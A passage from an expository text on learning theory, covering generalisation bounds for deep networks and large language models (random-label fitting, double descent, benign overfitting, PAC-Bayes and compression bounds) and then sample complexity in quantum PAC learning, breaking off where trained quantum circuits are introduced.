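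A learner that ignores its data is perfectly stable, so stability is not enough, and a learner must also come close to minimising the training error. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proved that, in Vapnik's general setting with a bounded loss, a problem is learnable exactly when some stable learning rule has a training error that approaches the minimum as the sample grows.

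## Models that can memorise their training data

A neural network computes its predictions from many adjustable weights. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. Many commonly used networks have enough weights to fit any labels for their training data. Guarantees based on the capacity of the class therefore give no useful bound on their generalisation error, although these networks often predict well on new data.

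### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The results below are for training without weight decay or any other usual measure against overfitting.

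| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

With true labels, all four had a training error of zero. With random labels, they fitted the training set almost as well and training took only slightly longer, but there was no pattern to learn and their test error was no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels. The small Inception network generalised well even without weight decay and randomly cropped images, which reduced its test error on true labels from 14.3 to 11 per cent.

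A capacity bound limits the generalisation gap by a margin that depends on the class, not on the hypothesis learned. When the same photographs have random labels, the Inception network has zero training error and a risk of 90 per cent, so a valid margin for 50,000 examples must be at least 90 percentage points. The network trained on true labels comes from the same class, so the same margin applies. The bound therefore cannot rule out a risk of 90 per cent for that network, although its test error was 14 per cent.

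Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer network with 2m + n weights that can fit any labels on m points in n dimensions. This is stronger evidence than fitting one set of random labels, which does not prove that a class can fit every set. For CIFAR-10, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any of the four networks. When labels are yes-or-no, a class that can fit every labelling of the sample has the largest possible Rademacher complexity, and its VC dimension is at least the sample size.

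The fundamental theorem is consistent with this experiment because the theorem concerns learners that must succeed on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability on every distribution and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

### Restricting the class to what training finds

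One response was to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that SGD finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that even with this restriction, uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. Each input has a short part that depends on the label and a long part of D random numbers, where D is much larger than the sample size m. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results to get a weight vector. It then labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with this vector.

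The score is that inner product multiplied by the true label, so a positive score means a correct prediction. On a new input, the short part contributes 4 to the score, and the noise contributes almost nothing because it is nearly at right angles to the noise in the training set. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32 more because the weight vector contains a copy of it, so the total is about 36. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input lowers the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the learned rule gets every one of these altered examples wrong.

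The altered sample is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a set of samples with total probability δ, but the set must be the same for every hypothesis. If δ is at most 1/4, this set cannot include one member of every pair of original and altered samples. At least one pair therefore lies entirely outside it, and the rule learned from one member of that pair has a risk near zero but a training error of 100 per cent on the other. The tightest possible bound is therefore close to 1, even though every rule under consideration has negligible risk.

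Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. In another experiment on handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43 as the training set size m grew, while two published bounds on the generalisation gap rose at least as fast as m^0.68.

Their theorem covers bounds on the gap in both directions, but it does not rule out that such bounds could succeed for networks trained with explicit regularisation. They show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, described below, also fail in the linear example. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) avoids the failure in another way for linear regression, by considering only short weight vectors that fit the current sample exactly. This excludes the case that caused the failure, because a rule learned from the original sample does not fit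 the altered one.

### Double descent

According to the textbook account, the risk of ERM falls and then rises as the class grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that it can then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. They fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a weighted sum of N random wave-like functions, using ERM with the squared loss. When many weight vectors tied for the lowest training error, they chose the one with the smallest norm, or length.

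Test error followed the usual U-shape at first, then peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough functions to fit every training example and was useless as a classifier. With more functions, training error stayed at zero, but test error fell below its lowest value before the peak. Belkin and colleagues saw similar curves for random forests and for a small neural network. The network was trained on 4,000 images in ten categories, and its test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, the number of images multiplied by the number of categories.

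Their explanation is that when a model has just enough functions to fit the data, only one set of weights fits exactly, even if the resulting curve is erratic. With more functions, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the one with the smallest norm tends to give a smoother curve. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, increasing the number of functions from 40 to 4,000 reduced this norm, suitably scaled, from 695 to 159.

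Every model beyond the peak minimises the training error, so they differ in which minimiser the method picks. The good and bad ERM rules for problems with many labels differed in the same way. A small norm only partly explains which minimisers generalise well. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed a set of digit images before fitting them exactly, the norm of the solution rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

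### When fitting noise does little harm

A model that fits noisy labels exactly also fits the noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which this is harmless for linear regression with the squared loss, when the learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the sample exactly.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the inputs have variance 1 in each of 10 directions and variance 0.0001 in each of 100,000 others. Estimating the weights for the 10 strong directions adds about 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, of the noise variance to the risk, as in ordinary regression. The solution uses the weak directions to reproduce the remaining noise. In those directions, each training input is nearly at right angles to the others and to any new input, so the memorised noise has little effect on new predictions and adds only about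 1,000/100,000, or another 1 per cent, of the noise variance.

In general, the noise increases the risk by an amount of order

σ²·(k/m + m/R),

where σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. To compute R, add up the variances of the weak directions, square the total and divide by the sum of their squares. If the weak directions all have the same variance, R is simply their number. The weak directions begin at the first point where the total variance that remains is at least a constant times m times the largest single variance in it.

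Fitting noise is therefore harmless when there are few strong directions and far more weak ones than examples. The total variance must also be small compared with m, or the solution spreads the true signal into the weak directions too. Bartlett and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the condition on the noise term is necessary as well as sufficient. A fixed distribution with infinitely many directions meets this condition only if the variances shrink almost exactly as 1/k. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample.

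The theorem does not extend to neural networks in general. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Structural risk minimisation gives different classes different margins. PAC-Bayes bounds go further and let the margin depend on the rule that the learner ends up with. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces them to John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson, and to David McAllester. The learner fixes a probability distribution P over hypotheses, called the prior, before seeing the data. After training, it may choose any other distribution Q. For losses between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

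R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)).

R(Q) is the average risk of a hypothesis drawn at random from Q, and R̂(Q) is its average training error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses h drawn from Q, and it measures how far Q is from the prior P. The last logarithm grows with the confidence required, which loosens the bound. The bound holds even if the prior is a bad guess, but it is then loose.

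With a uniform prior over the mail provider's 1,000 rules, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9, if Q puts all its probability on one rule. It falls to ln 20, or 3.0, if Q is uniform over 50 equally good rules.

For a neural network, let P add independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each initial weight, and let Q add the same noise to each trained weight. The divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2·0.1². If training moved the weights a distance of 10, the divergence is 5,000. Suppose the noisy network has a training error of 3 per cent on 50,000 examples. With δ = 0.01, the margin is 22 points, so the risk is guaranteed to be at most 25 per cent. The number of weights does not appear in this calculation, but the bound depends heavily on how much noise the network can tolerate. If it could tolerate a standard deviation of only 0.01, the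 divergence would be 500,000 and the bound would be vacuous.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) emphasises a simpler version of the bound for a single hypothesis, with a prior that favours short descriptions. This is the description-length bound from structural risk minimisation, and it can be computed for any trained network from its training error and compressed file size.

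The file has to be very small. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the small Inception network takes up 53 million bits, which gives a margin of about 1,900 percentage points with 50,000 examples. A margin of 10 points requires a file of about 1,400 bits, less than 180 bytes. Researchers get closer to such sizes by searching only a small set of possible weights and rounding the result coarsely. Wilson cites a 95 per cent confidence bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights.

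### How much the learner reveals about its sample

Another kind of bound depends on the mutual information I between the sample and the learned hypothesis, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. For losses between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is at most √(I/(2m)), where m is the sample size and I is in natural-logarithm units. But the mutual information can be large even for easy problems. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of only 1, yet for any proper learner that fits its sample, the mutual information under the worst-case distribution grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases.

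Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a remedy in 2020 that resembles the ghost sample. They draw m pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. They then measure how much the learned hypothesis reveals about the coin tosses, an amount that cannot exceed m bits. A variant measures only how much the hypothesis's pattern of errors on the 2m examples reveals about the tosses. If that amount is J, the average risk is at most twice the average training error plus 3J/m.

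For ERM, the Sauer lemma limits J to d·ln m + 2, so this bound has a logarithmic factor that the best learners avoid. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, removed the factor with a randomised vote. Their learner shuffles the sample, divides it into five parts, adjusts each part to imitate independent draws, and takes a majority vote among five hypotheses, each trained on one part. When the vote is wrong on an example, at least three hypotheses are wrong. Only one hypothesis's part can involve that example or its partner, so at least two of the other four are wrong. These errors are independent given the 2m examples and the random division, so the probability that both occur is a product of two small numbers, as in the proof for the majority of three.

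J is then at most a constant times d, which gives the optimal average risk of order d/m in the realisable setting. The constant is so large that, if each voter's average risk is d divided by its number of examples, the bound exceeds 1 unless there are about 29,000 examples per unit of VC dimension. It is not known whether some learner can reveal so little through its whole hypothesis, and not just through its errors. The result shows that analysing the algorithm can give as good a bound as the best analysis of the class, but it does not cover networks trained by SGD.

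### Guarantees for large language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the cross-entropy. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats (natural-logarithm units), or 15.6 bits, so a bound above that level is vacuous.

The first useful bounds, by Sanae Lotfi and co-authors, treated whole documents as the independent examples. They required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, work with individual tokens instead. They tested Pythia models of 70 million parameters and up on their training text, at about 20 tokens per parameter and with weights rounded to 4 bits. For typical values and 3-bit weights, they estimate a generalisation gap of at most 1.8 nats, added to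 a training loss of about 2 nats. A total loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 45 tokens, while the training loss alone is equivalent to choosing among about 7.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features active inside it instead of its number of weights. With a calibration set of 200,000, the upper bound on the loss is 0.8 bits below the loss from guessing for GPT-2 Small and 4.4 bits below it for Gemma-2B. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small is vacuous.

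| Model | Size of calibration set | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 bits | 20.11 bits | 15.62 bits |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 bits | 15.42 bits | 17.97 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

Much tighter guarantees are possible for fine-tuning, because the original model can be part of the prior. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. They used between 439,000 and 2.5 million tasks each for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a larger update to the weights, then trained a much smaller one to imitate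 it and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's and within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

This bound counts only the description of the update. In three of the areas, the part of the penalty that depends on this description was 7 to 8 per cent, which implies that the description was smaller than a kilobyte. The guarantee covers new tasks from the same source, provided the original model was fixed independently of the sample. It would not hold if Qwen's earlier training data had included the same questions.

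The prior also matters when the learner adjusts only the prompt, the text that instructs the model. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take so many forms that, with 500 examples, a uniform prior bounds the gap between training error and true error at 74 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains useful bounds from more informative priors.

### Whether the classical theory failed

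Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one had yet found a precise measure under which such large networks are simple. Many readers took this to mean that learning theory needed replacing. Wilson replies that only bounds based on the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and similar measures fail. Description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds, which are decades old, distinguish true labels from random ones because a network that has memorised random labels does not compress well. Wilson also reproduces the supposedly new effects in simple models. For example, a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that rises with the degree of each term fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but can also fit pure noise. Wilson also finds double descent in a paper from 1989, before modern deep learning.

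Wilson is right that no theorem was refuted. The capacity bounds are true for these networks but useless. A bound based on compression does not explain why SGD finds rules that compress well, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge of their own results. The guarantee often applies to a compressed or noisy version of the network, and Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows that such a guarantee cannot always carry over to the original. Researchers can use the older theory to certify that some large models generalise, but they could not have used it to predict which ones would.

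ERM still describes the objective of most training, although networks are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy as a substitute for the 0–1 loss, and SGD need not reach the minimum. When many sets of weights have zero training error, ERM does not determine which one training will find. That depends on the network, the starting point and the optimiser. In linear regression, for instance, SGD that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so if it reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm.

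Large language models, by contrast, are often trained on more tokens than they have parameters, with only about one pass through the data. If each batch is new and drawn independently from D, each step of SGD follows an unbiased estimate of the slope of the risk itself. Training then approximates risk minimisation directly, and memorisation is a concern mainly when the same text appears repeatedly.

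## Whether quantum data reduces the number of examples needed

Every bound so far assumes ordinary examples, each with one input and one label. A single quantum state can hold the labels of all possible inputs, so a learner might need fewer examples if the data is quantum. Whether it does depends on which distributions it must handle, and on whether it receives only the states or also the circuit that prepares them.

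### The quantum example

Nader Bshouty and Jeffrey Jackson proposed a quantum version of PAC learning in 1995. For a distribution D over inputs and a target rule c, their learner receives copies of the state

Σ √D(x) |x, c(x)⟩,

where the sum runs over all inputs x, and |x, c(x)⟩ is a register that holds the bits of x followed by the label. This state is called a quantum example. In the agnostic setting, the amplitude of |x, y⟩ is the square root of the probability of the pair (x, y).

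Measuring a quantum example gives the pair (x, c(x)) with probability D(x), which is equivalent to drawing one ordinary example. A quantum learner can therefore measure each state as it arrives and run the best classical algorithm on the results, so it never needs more examples than a classical learner. It can need fewer only if it operates on the states before measuring them, so that the amplitudes of different inputs combine or cancel.

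### A hidden parity rule

For some rules and some distributions, quantum data greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose all 1,000-bit input strings are equally likely, and a hidden 1,000-bit string a selects some of the positions. The label is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in the selected positions, and 0 otherwise.

Each ordinary example gives the learner one linear equation about the 1,000 unknown bits of a. Collecting 1,000 independent equations takes about 1,002 random examples on average. Stopping slightly early is almost useless. After 990 independent equations, 1,024 candidates for a remain, and they split evenly between predicting 0 and predicting 1 on all but one in 1,024 of the inputs.

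With quantum examples, the learner can use Fourier sampling, a method due to Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani. Arunachalam and de Wolf describe how to apply it to a quantum example:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to the label qubit and measure that qubit. The result is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 0, the remaining state contains no information about a, and the learner starts again with a new copy.
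2. If the result is 1, the label has turned into a sign. Each input x now has amplitude +1/√(2¹⁰⁰⁰) if its label was 0 and −1/√(2¹⁰⁰⁰) if its label was 1.
3. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of the 1,000 input qubits and measure them. The result is a.

The last step works because the amplitude of every string other than a cancels to 0. With two-bit inputs and a = 10, the label is the first bit, so the signs for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are +, +, − and −. The final amplitude of a string s is the average of these signs after flipping the sign of each input that s labels 1. For s = 10, all four signs become positive, so the amplitude is 1. For each of the other three strings, two signs are positive and two are negative, so the amplitude is 0.

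One quantum example therefore reveals all 1,000 bits with probability 1/2, and the measurement result shows whether the attempt worked. Seven examples give at least a 99 per cent chance of recovering the bits.

When the target is not a parity rule, Fourier sampling returns s with probability equal to the square of the correlation between the target and the parity rule for s. This correlation is the fraction of inputs on which the two rules agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. Bshouty and Jackson used this to learn rules of the form "flag a message if it contains both of these words, or both of those". When such a rule has k alternatives, its correlation with some parity rule is of order 1/k, and Fourier sampling finds that parity rule with probability of order 1/k². Boosting, which combines many slightly useful rules into an accurate one, then learns the target in polynomial time.

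### Learning under every distribution

PAC learning requires success for every D, not only for uniform inputs. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, proved that under this requirement quantum examples save at most a constant factor. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of quantum examples needed is of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable setting, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

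Optimal classical learners achieve the same rates. Earlier quantum lower bounds for the realisable setting had not ruled out a saving that grew with d, and there had been no quantum lower bounds for the agnostic setting.

The proof treats learning as a problem of telling quantum states apart. The relevant quantity is the overlap of two states, which for quantum examples of two rules under the same D is simply the probability that the rules agree on a random input. States with overlap 0 can be distinguished with certainty, and states with overlap 1 are identical. If the overlap is v and both states are equally likely, the best possible measurement identifies the right one with probability

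1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 − v²).

With T copies, the overlap falls to vᵀ.

Suppose two rules differ on a single input that has probability 5 per cent. The quantum example states for the two rules then have an overlap of 0.95, and a quantum learner needs 32 copies to identify the right rule with 99 per cent confidence. A classical learner needs 77 examples, because it cannot tell the rules apart until that input appears. The quantum advantage approaches a factor of two as the required confidence rises, and it does not grow if the input is made rarer.

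The agnostic case is similar. Suppose each label is the toss of a coin that lands on one side with probability 52.5 per cent, and the learner must find out which side. The two possible quantum states have an overlap of 0.99875, so identifying the right one with 99 per cent confidence takes 1,290 copies of the state, compared with about 2,160 ordinary tosses. Halving the coin's bias multiplies both numbers by about four, so quantum examples do not change the 1/ε² rate.

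Arunachalam and de Wolf bring in the VC dimension by taking d + 1 points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. A learner with risk at most ε must get at least three quarters of those d labels right, which requires on the order of d bits of information. An ordinary example reveals one of those d labels with probability 4ε, so it provides 4ε bits on average. The learner therefore needs on the order of d/ε examples.

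For quantum examples, this argument gives a bound that is too low by a logarithmic factor, because one quantum example can provide more information, up to order ε·log(d/ε) bits. Arunachalam and de Wolf remove the factor by considering only rules whose labels on the d points form an error-correcting code. Any two of these rules differ on at least an eighth of the points, so (after a change of constants) a learner that finds an approximately correct rule has identified the exact one. The learner must therefore identify one quantum state among exponentially many in d. They calculate that the "pretty good measurement", a standard procedure for this task, has a success probability that is exponentially small in d unless the number of copies of the state reaches order d/ε. The same holds for the best possible measurement, because the pretty good measurement's success probability is at least the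 square of the best possible.

The parity example is consistent with this theorem because it uses uniform inputs, which make parity rules easy to tell apart. Any two rules disagree on half of the inputs, so their quantum examples have an overlap of only 1/2, which falls to 0 after a successful first step of Fourier sampling. Other distributions make the same rules hard to tell apart. Suppose the all-zero input has probability 80 per cent, and each of the 1,000 inputs with a single 1 has probability 0.02 per cent. Each of those 1,000 inputs reveals only one bit of the hidden string a, and two strings that differ in one bit give states with an overlap of 0.9998. A classical learner needs about 3,500 examples to reach a risk of 5 per cent. The class has VC dimension 1,000, and on distributions of this kind the theorem limits a quantum learner to a constant-factor improvement. A learner that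 relies on Fourier sampling would fail here, so it is not a PAC learner for parity rules.

### Two more savings on uniform inputs

Proper learners can also benefit from quantum data. In the earlier example where each rule marks one of 101 inputs and D is uniform over the other 100, a classical proper learner faces the coupon collector's problem and needs about 519 draws on average to be sure which input is marked. *Proper vs Improper Quantum PAC learning* (2024) points out that the label is not needed here, because it is always 0.

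A quantum learner can instead measure whether each copy is the equal superposition of all 101 inputs. The answer is "no" with probability 1/101, and measuring the remaining state then gives the marked input with probability 100/101. This takes about 101 copies on average. *Quantum Coupon Collector* (Arunachalam, Belovs and colleagues, 2020) proved the general result: if only a few inputs are missing from a set of k, order k copies are enough, whereas random samples require order k·log k. The saving disappears when the number of missing inputs is proportional to k. Even with the saving, a proper quantum learner still needs about as many examples as an improper classical one.

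The gap is much larger when the learner needs to do only slightly better than guessing. Oliveira (2026), in *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime*, considers an arbitrary yes-or-no function of n bits with uniform inputs. From one quantum example, Oliveira's algorithm has at least a 53 per cent chance of producing a rule that is right on a fraction 1/2 + 0.001/2^(n/2) of inputs. To have more than a 50 per cent chance of doing the same, a classical learner needs on the order of 2^(n/2) labels, even if it can choose the inputs and has unlimited computing time. For n = 60, it needs at least two million labels to beat guessing by about one in a trillion.

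The 50 per cent threshold is essential to this result. A classical learner with no data can obtain a similar edge with a constant probability below one half. Ordinary Fourier sampling cannot cross the threshold either, because it depends on the square of a correlation and so cannot distinguish a rule slightly better than guessing from its opposite. Oliveira replaces parity rules with quadratic ones and uses interference to favour those with a positive correlation.

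Oliveira adds irrelevant input bits to extend the result to edges that shrink more slowly, though still faster than 1 over any power of n. At these edges, a quantum learner succeeds in polynomial time, but no classical learner does. A similarly robust separation for an edge of 1 over a fixed power of n would imply that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that randomised classical algorithms cannot solve every NP problem efficiently. Whether this is true is a major open question, so proving a separation at useful levels of accuracy is likely to need a breakthrough or an unproved assumption.

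### Running the circuit that prepares the data

A learner may have more than copies of the state. Salmon, Strelchuk and Gur (2023), in *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning*, let the learner run the circuit that prepares the quantum example, and also run it backwards. They argue that this is natural, since anyone who has the circuit as a list of gates can invert each gate and apply them in reverse order. Counting every run in either direction as one query, they obtain a learner for the realisable setting that needs at most order

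(1/√ε)·(d + log(1/δ))·log⁹(1/ε)

queries for every class and every distribution. They also prove that no learner can use fewer than order d/√ε.

The theorem about copies does not rule this out, because it assumes that the learner applies a fixed measurement to the states it receives. If the learner runs the circuit as part of its own computation, its measurement also depends on the target rule.

The gain comes from Grover's search algorithm. Suppose the learner has a hypothesis h with a risk of 0.0001 and wants to find an input that h mislabels. With ordinary examples, this takes 10,000 draws on average. In the quantum example, the mislabelled inputs have a total amplitude of √0.0001, or 0.01. Each Grover step first reverses the sign of every input that h mislabels, which the learner can do because the label is in the register. It then reflects the state about the original state, which takes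 one backward and one forward run of the circuit. At first, each step adds about 0.02 to the amplitude, whereas each ordinary draw adds about 0.0001 to the probability of having found a mislabelled input. After 78 steps, or 157 runs in total, a measurement almost certainly returns a mislabelled input.

The learner does not know the risk of h, so it cannot tell how many search steps to take. Salmon and colleagues choose the number at random below a limit of about 2/√ε, which succeeds with probability at least 9 per cent whenever the risk is at least ε. They use this search to find counterexamples for a classical algorithm that repeatedly proposes hypotheses. The search may keep failing when a hypothesis is already good, so the learner has a fixed number of attempts. If the attempts run out, most of them were probably made on good hypotheses, and a vote among all the hypotheses, weighted by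 the number of attempts made on each, has a risk below 4ε. Running the procedure with a smaller ε gives the required accuracy.

The ninth power comes from the classical algorithm, which needs (d + log(1/δ))·log⁹(1/ε) counterexamples, up to a constant. At ε = 0.0001, replacing 1/ε with 1/√ε divides the bound by 100, but the factor log⁹(1/ε) multiplies it by about 5 × 10⁸ (using natural logarithms). If all the unstated constants were 1, the quantum bound would fall below the classical one only for ε less than about 10⁻³⁴. A better algorithm might remove most of this logarithmic factor, since the lower bound does not contain it. For now, the theorem establishes how the number of queries grows as ε shrinks, but does not guarantee a saving at any accuracy a user would ask for.

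### Circuits that run only forwards

Sometimes a learner can run a process but not reverse it, for instance when the process is a sealed device. Salmon and colleagues left open whether forward runs alone would give an advantage. Isogai, Yoshida and Murao (2026), in *Advantage of Sample Complexity in Quantum PAC Learning Requires Inverse Access*, proved that they do not in the worst case, where the learner needs as many runs as it would ordinary examples, up to a constant factor. This holds in both the realisable and the agnostic setting.

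Forward access allows more than collecting copies. The circuit turns a fixed starting state into the quantum example, but the learner can also run it on any other state, and the output might reveal something about the data. The proof shows that this extra freedom need not help.

Many different circuits prepare the same quantum example but act differently on other inputs. Isogai and colleagues choose at random how the circuit acts on those other inputs. They also let the circuit act on a space of very large dimension N, although the quantum examples lie in a known part of it with dimension r, at most 2d. Adding unused qubits increases N without changing the learning problem. When the learner feeds in anything other than the starting state, the output is a nearly random direction in this large space and almost always lies outside the part that contains the data. A simulator can produce such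 outputs without knowing the target, and it supplies a copy of the quantum example when the learner feeds in the starting state.

The simulator therefore replaces q runs of the circuit with q copies of the state, and the probability of any outcome changes by at most

q·(r − 1)/(N − 1).

With d = 10, r = 20, 1,000 runs and a circuit on 30 qubits, this is about 0.00002. If a learner beat the classical rate with forward runs, the simulator would turn it into one that beat the same rate with copies, which Arunachalam and de Wolf showed to be impossible.

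The result depends on allowing N to be large. If N is only a constant times d, the learner can estimate the entire quantum example from forward runs, and the number of runs grows as 1/√ε in the realisable setting, though with a worse dependence on d. A learner can also construct the inverse from forward runs, but each use of the inverse then takes on the order of N² forward runs.

The table compares the kinds of access and omits constant factors. The last two rows assume a fixed failure probability, and the last row also omits logarithmic factors.

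| What the learner can use | Realisable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Copies of the quantum example | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Preparing circuit, forwards only | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Preparing circuit and its inverse | at least d/√ε, at most (d + log(1/δ))·log⁹(1/ε)/√ε | open |
| Forwards only, N of order d | at most d^(3/2)/√ε | at most d^(3/2)/ε |
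| Circuit and inverse, N of order d | at most d/√ε | at most d/ε |

The open entry means no one has determined whether the inverse improves on 1/ε² for agnostic learning in general. Isogai and colleagues settle only the forward case.

### Two quantum computers with different data

*A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (Chen, 2026) gives both learners a quantum computer and changes only the data, to separate the effect of the data from that of the machine.

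Both learners can query a function g that turns n-bit strings into other n-bit strings with no apparent pattern. There is also a secret string a. The label of an input x is

f(x) = g(x) ⊕ g(x ⊕ a),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The inputs x and x ⊕ a always have the same label. The learner's task is to produce a program that generates new pairs (x, f(x)) with x uniformly distributed.

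Given quantum examples, the learner can use Simon's algorithm to find a. It measures the label, which usually leaves an equal superposition of x and x ⊕ a. It then applies Hadamard gates and measures the input, which gives one random linear equation about a. A number of examples proportional to n is enough to determine a. Chen shows that for nearly every g, other inputs share a label too rarely to prevent this. The finished program picks a random x and queries g twice to compute the label.

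With ordinary examples, a repeated label would reveal *a* in the same way, but a repeat is unlikely before about 2^(n/2) examples. Chen concludes that no efficient learner with only ordinary examples can do the task, even on a quantum computer. The same holds for prediction on uniform inputs, since anyone with an accurate rule for *f* could generate pairs by choosing *x* at random and labelling it with the rule's prediction.

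Chen's comparison of order n quantum examples with 2^(n/2) ordinary ones applies only to learners that make few queries to g. A learner with unlimited queries could test every possible a against two ordinary examples, and usually only the right one would fit both, so the separation is in efficient learning rather than in the amount of data alone. The proof also treats g as a black box, so it does not cover a g given as a program whose code the learner can study.

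### Where quantum examples could come from

Most data sets consist of ordinary records, and no one can turn them into quantum examples of the distribution they came from. Amplitudes for different inputs can interfere only if nothing outside the state records which input occurred. If such a record exists, as it does in a mail provider's archive, the state behaves like a random ordinary example.

The provider could load its 2,000 messages into a superposition in which each has amplitude 1/√2,000. That state is a quantum example for the sample rather than for D, and it contains only the 2,000 labels the provider already had. In the parity problem, a superposition of 500 stored examples determines at most 500 bits of the hidden string, however many copies the learner makes. Since the provider has the circuit that loads the messages, it could use Grover's algorithm to search them for mistakes,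 but this would reduce computing time without reducing the number of examples needed.

Quantum examples are more plausible when the labels come from a device that accepts superpositions. If the learner knows the input distribution D, it can prepare the inputs itself and obtain a quantum example with one query to the device. But direct access to the device is then more useful than the examples it produces. To find a single marked input among a million, Grover's algorithm needs about 800 queries, whereas a learner given uniform quantum examples needs a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. Arunachalam and de Wolf concede that access to quantum examples, which are fragile states, is not always realistic, but suggest that some quantum process might supply them.

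Physics experiments are the most natural source of quantum data. Chang and Cerezo (2025), in *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning*, report that quantum learning methods have measurably improved how these experiments extract information. For classical data, they describe the evidence as a mix of promising heuristics, negative theorems and separations for contrived tasks.

In such experiments the input is often an unknown quantum state with an ordinary label attached. This model differs from Bshouty and Jackson's, and the classical theory carries over to it less well. *Analysis of the sample complexity for PAC-learning functions defined over quantum states* (2026) shows that the VC dimension does not determine the number of examples needed in this model, and that some classes cannot be learned. Two input states with different labels can be so similar that no measurement reliably tells them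 apart, which does not happen with inputs written in bits. When the possible input states are linearly independent, the paper proves an upper bound on the number of examples similar to the classical one.

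## Trained quantum circuits as learners

Most quantum learners that researchers have built run a parametrised quantum circuit, a circuit with adjustable gates, on ordinary records or on labelled states from a laboratory, rather than on quantum examples. Researchers train the circuit much as they would a neural network. This training is approximate ERM, so two classical questions apply: which hypotheses the circuit can produce, and how far its training error can lie below its risk.

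### From an input to a prediction

The smallest trained quantum circuit has one qubit and one adjustable gate. Suppose each input x is an angle and each label y is +1 or −1.

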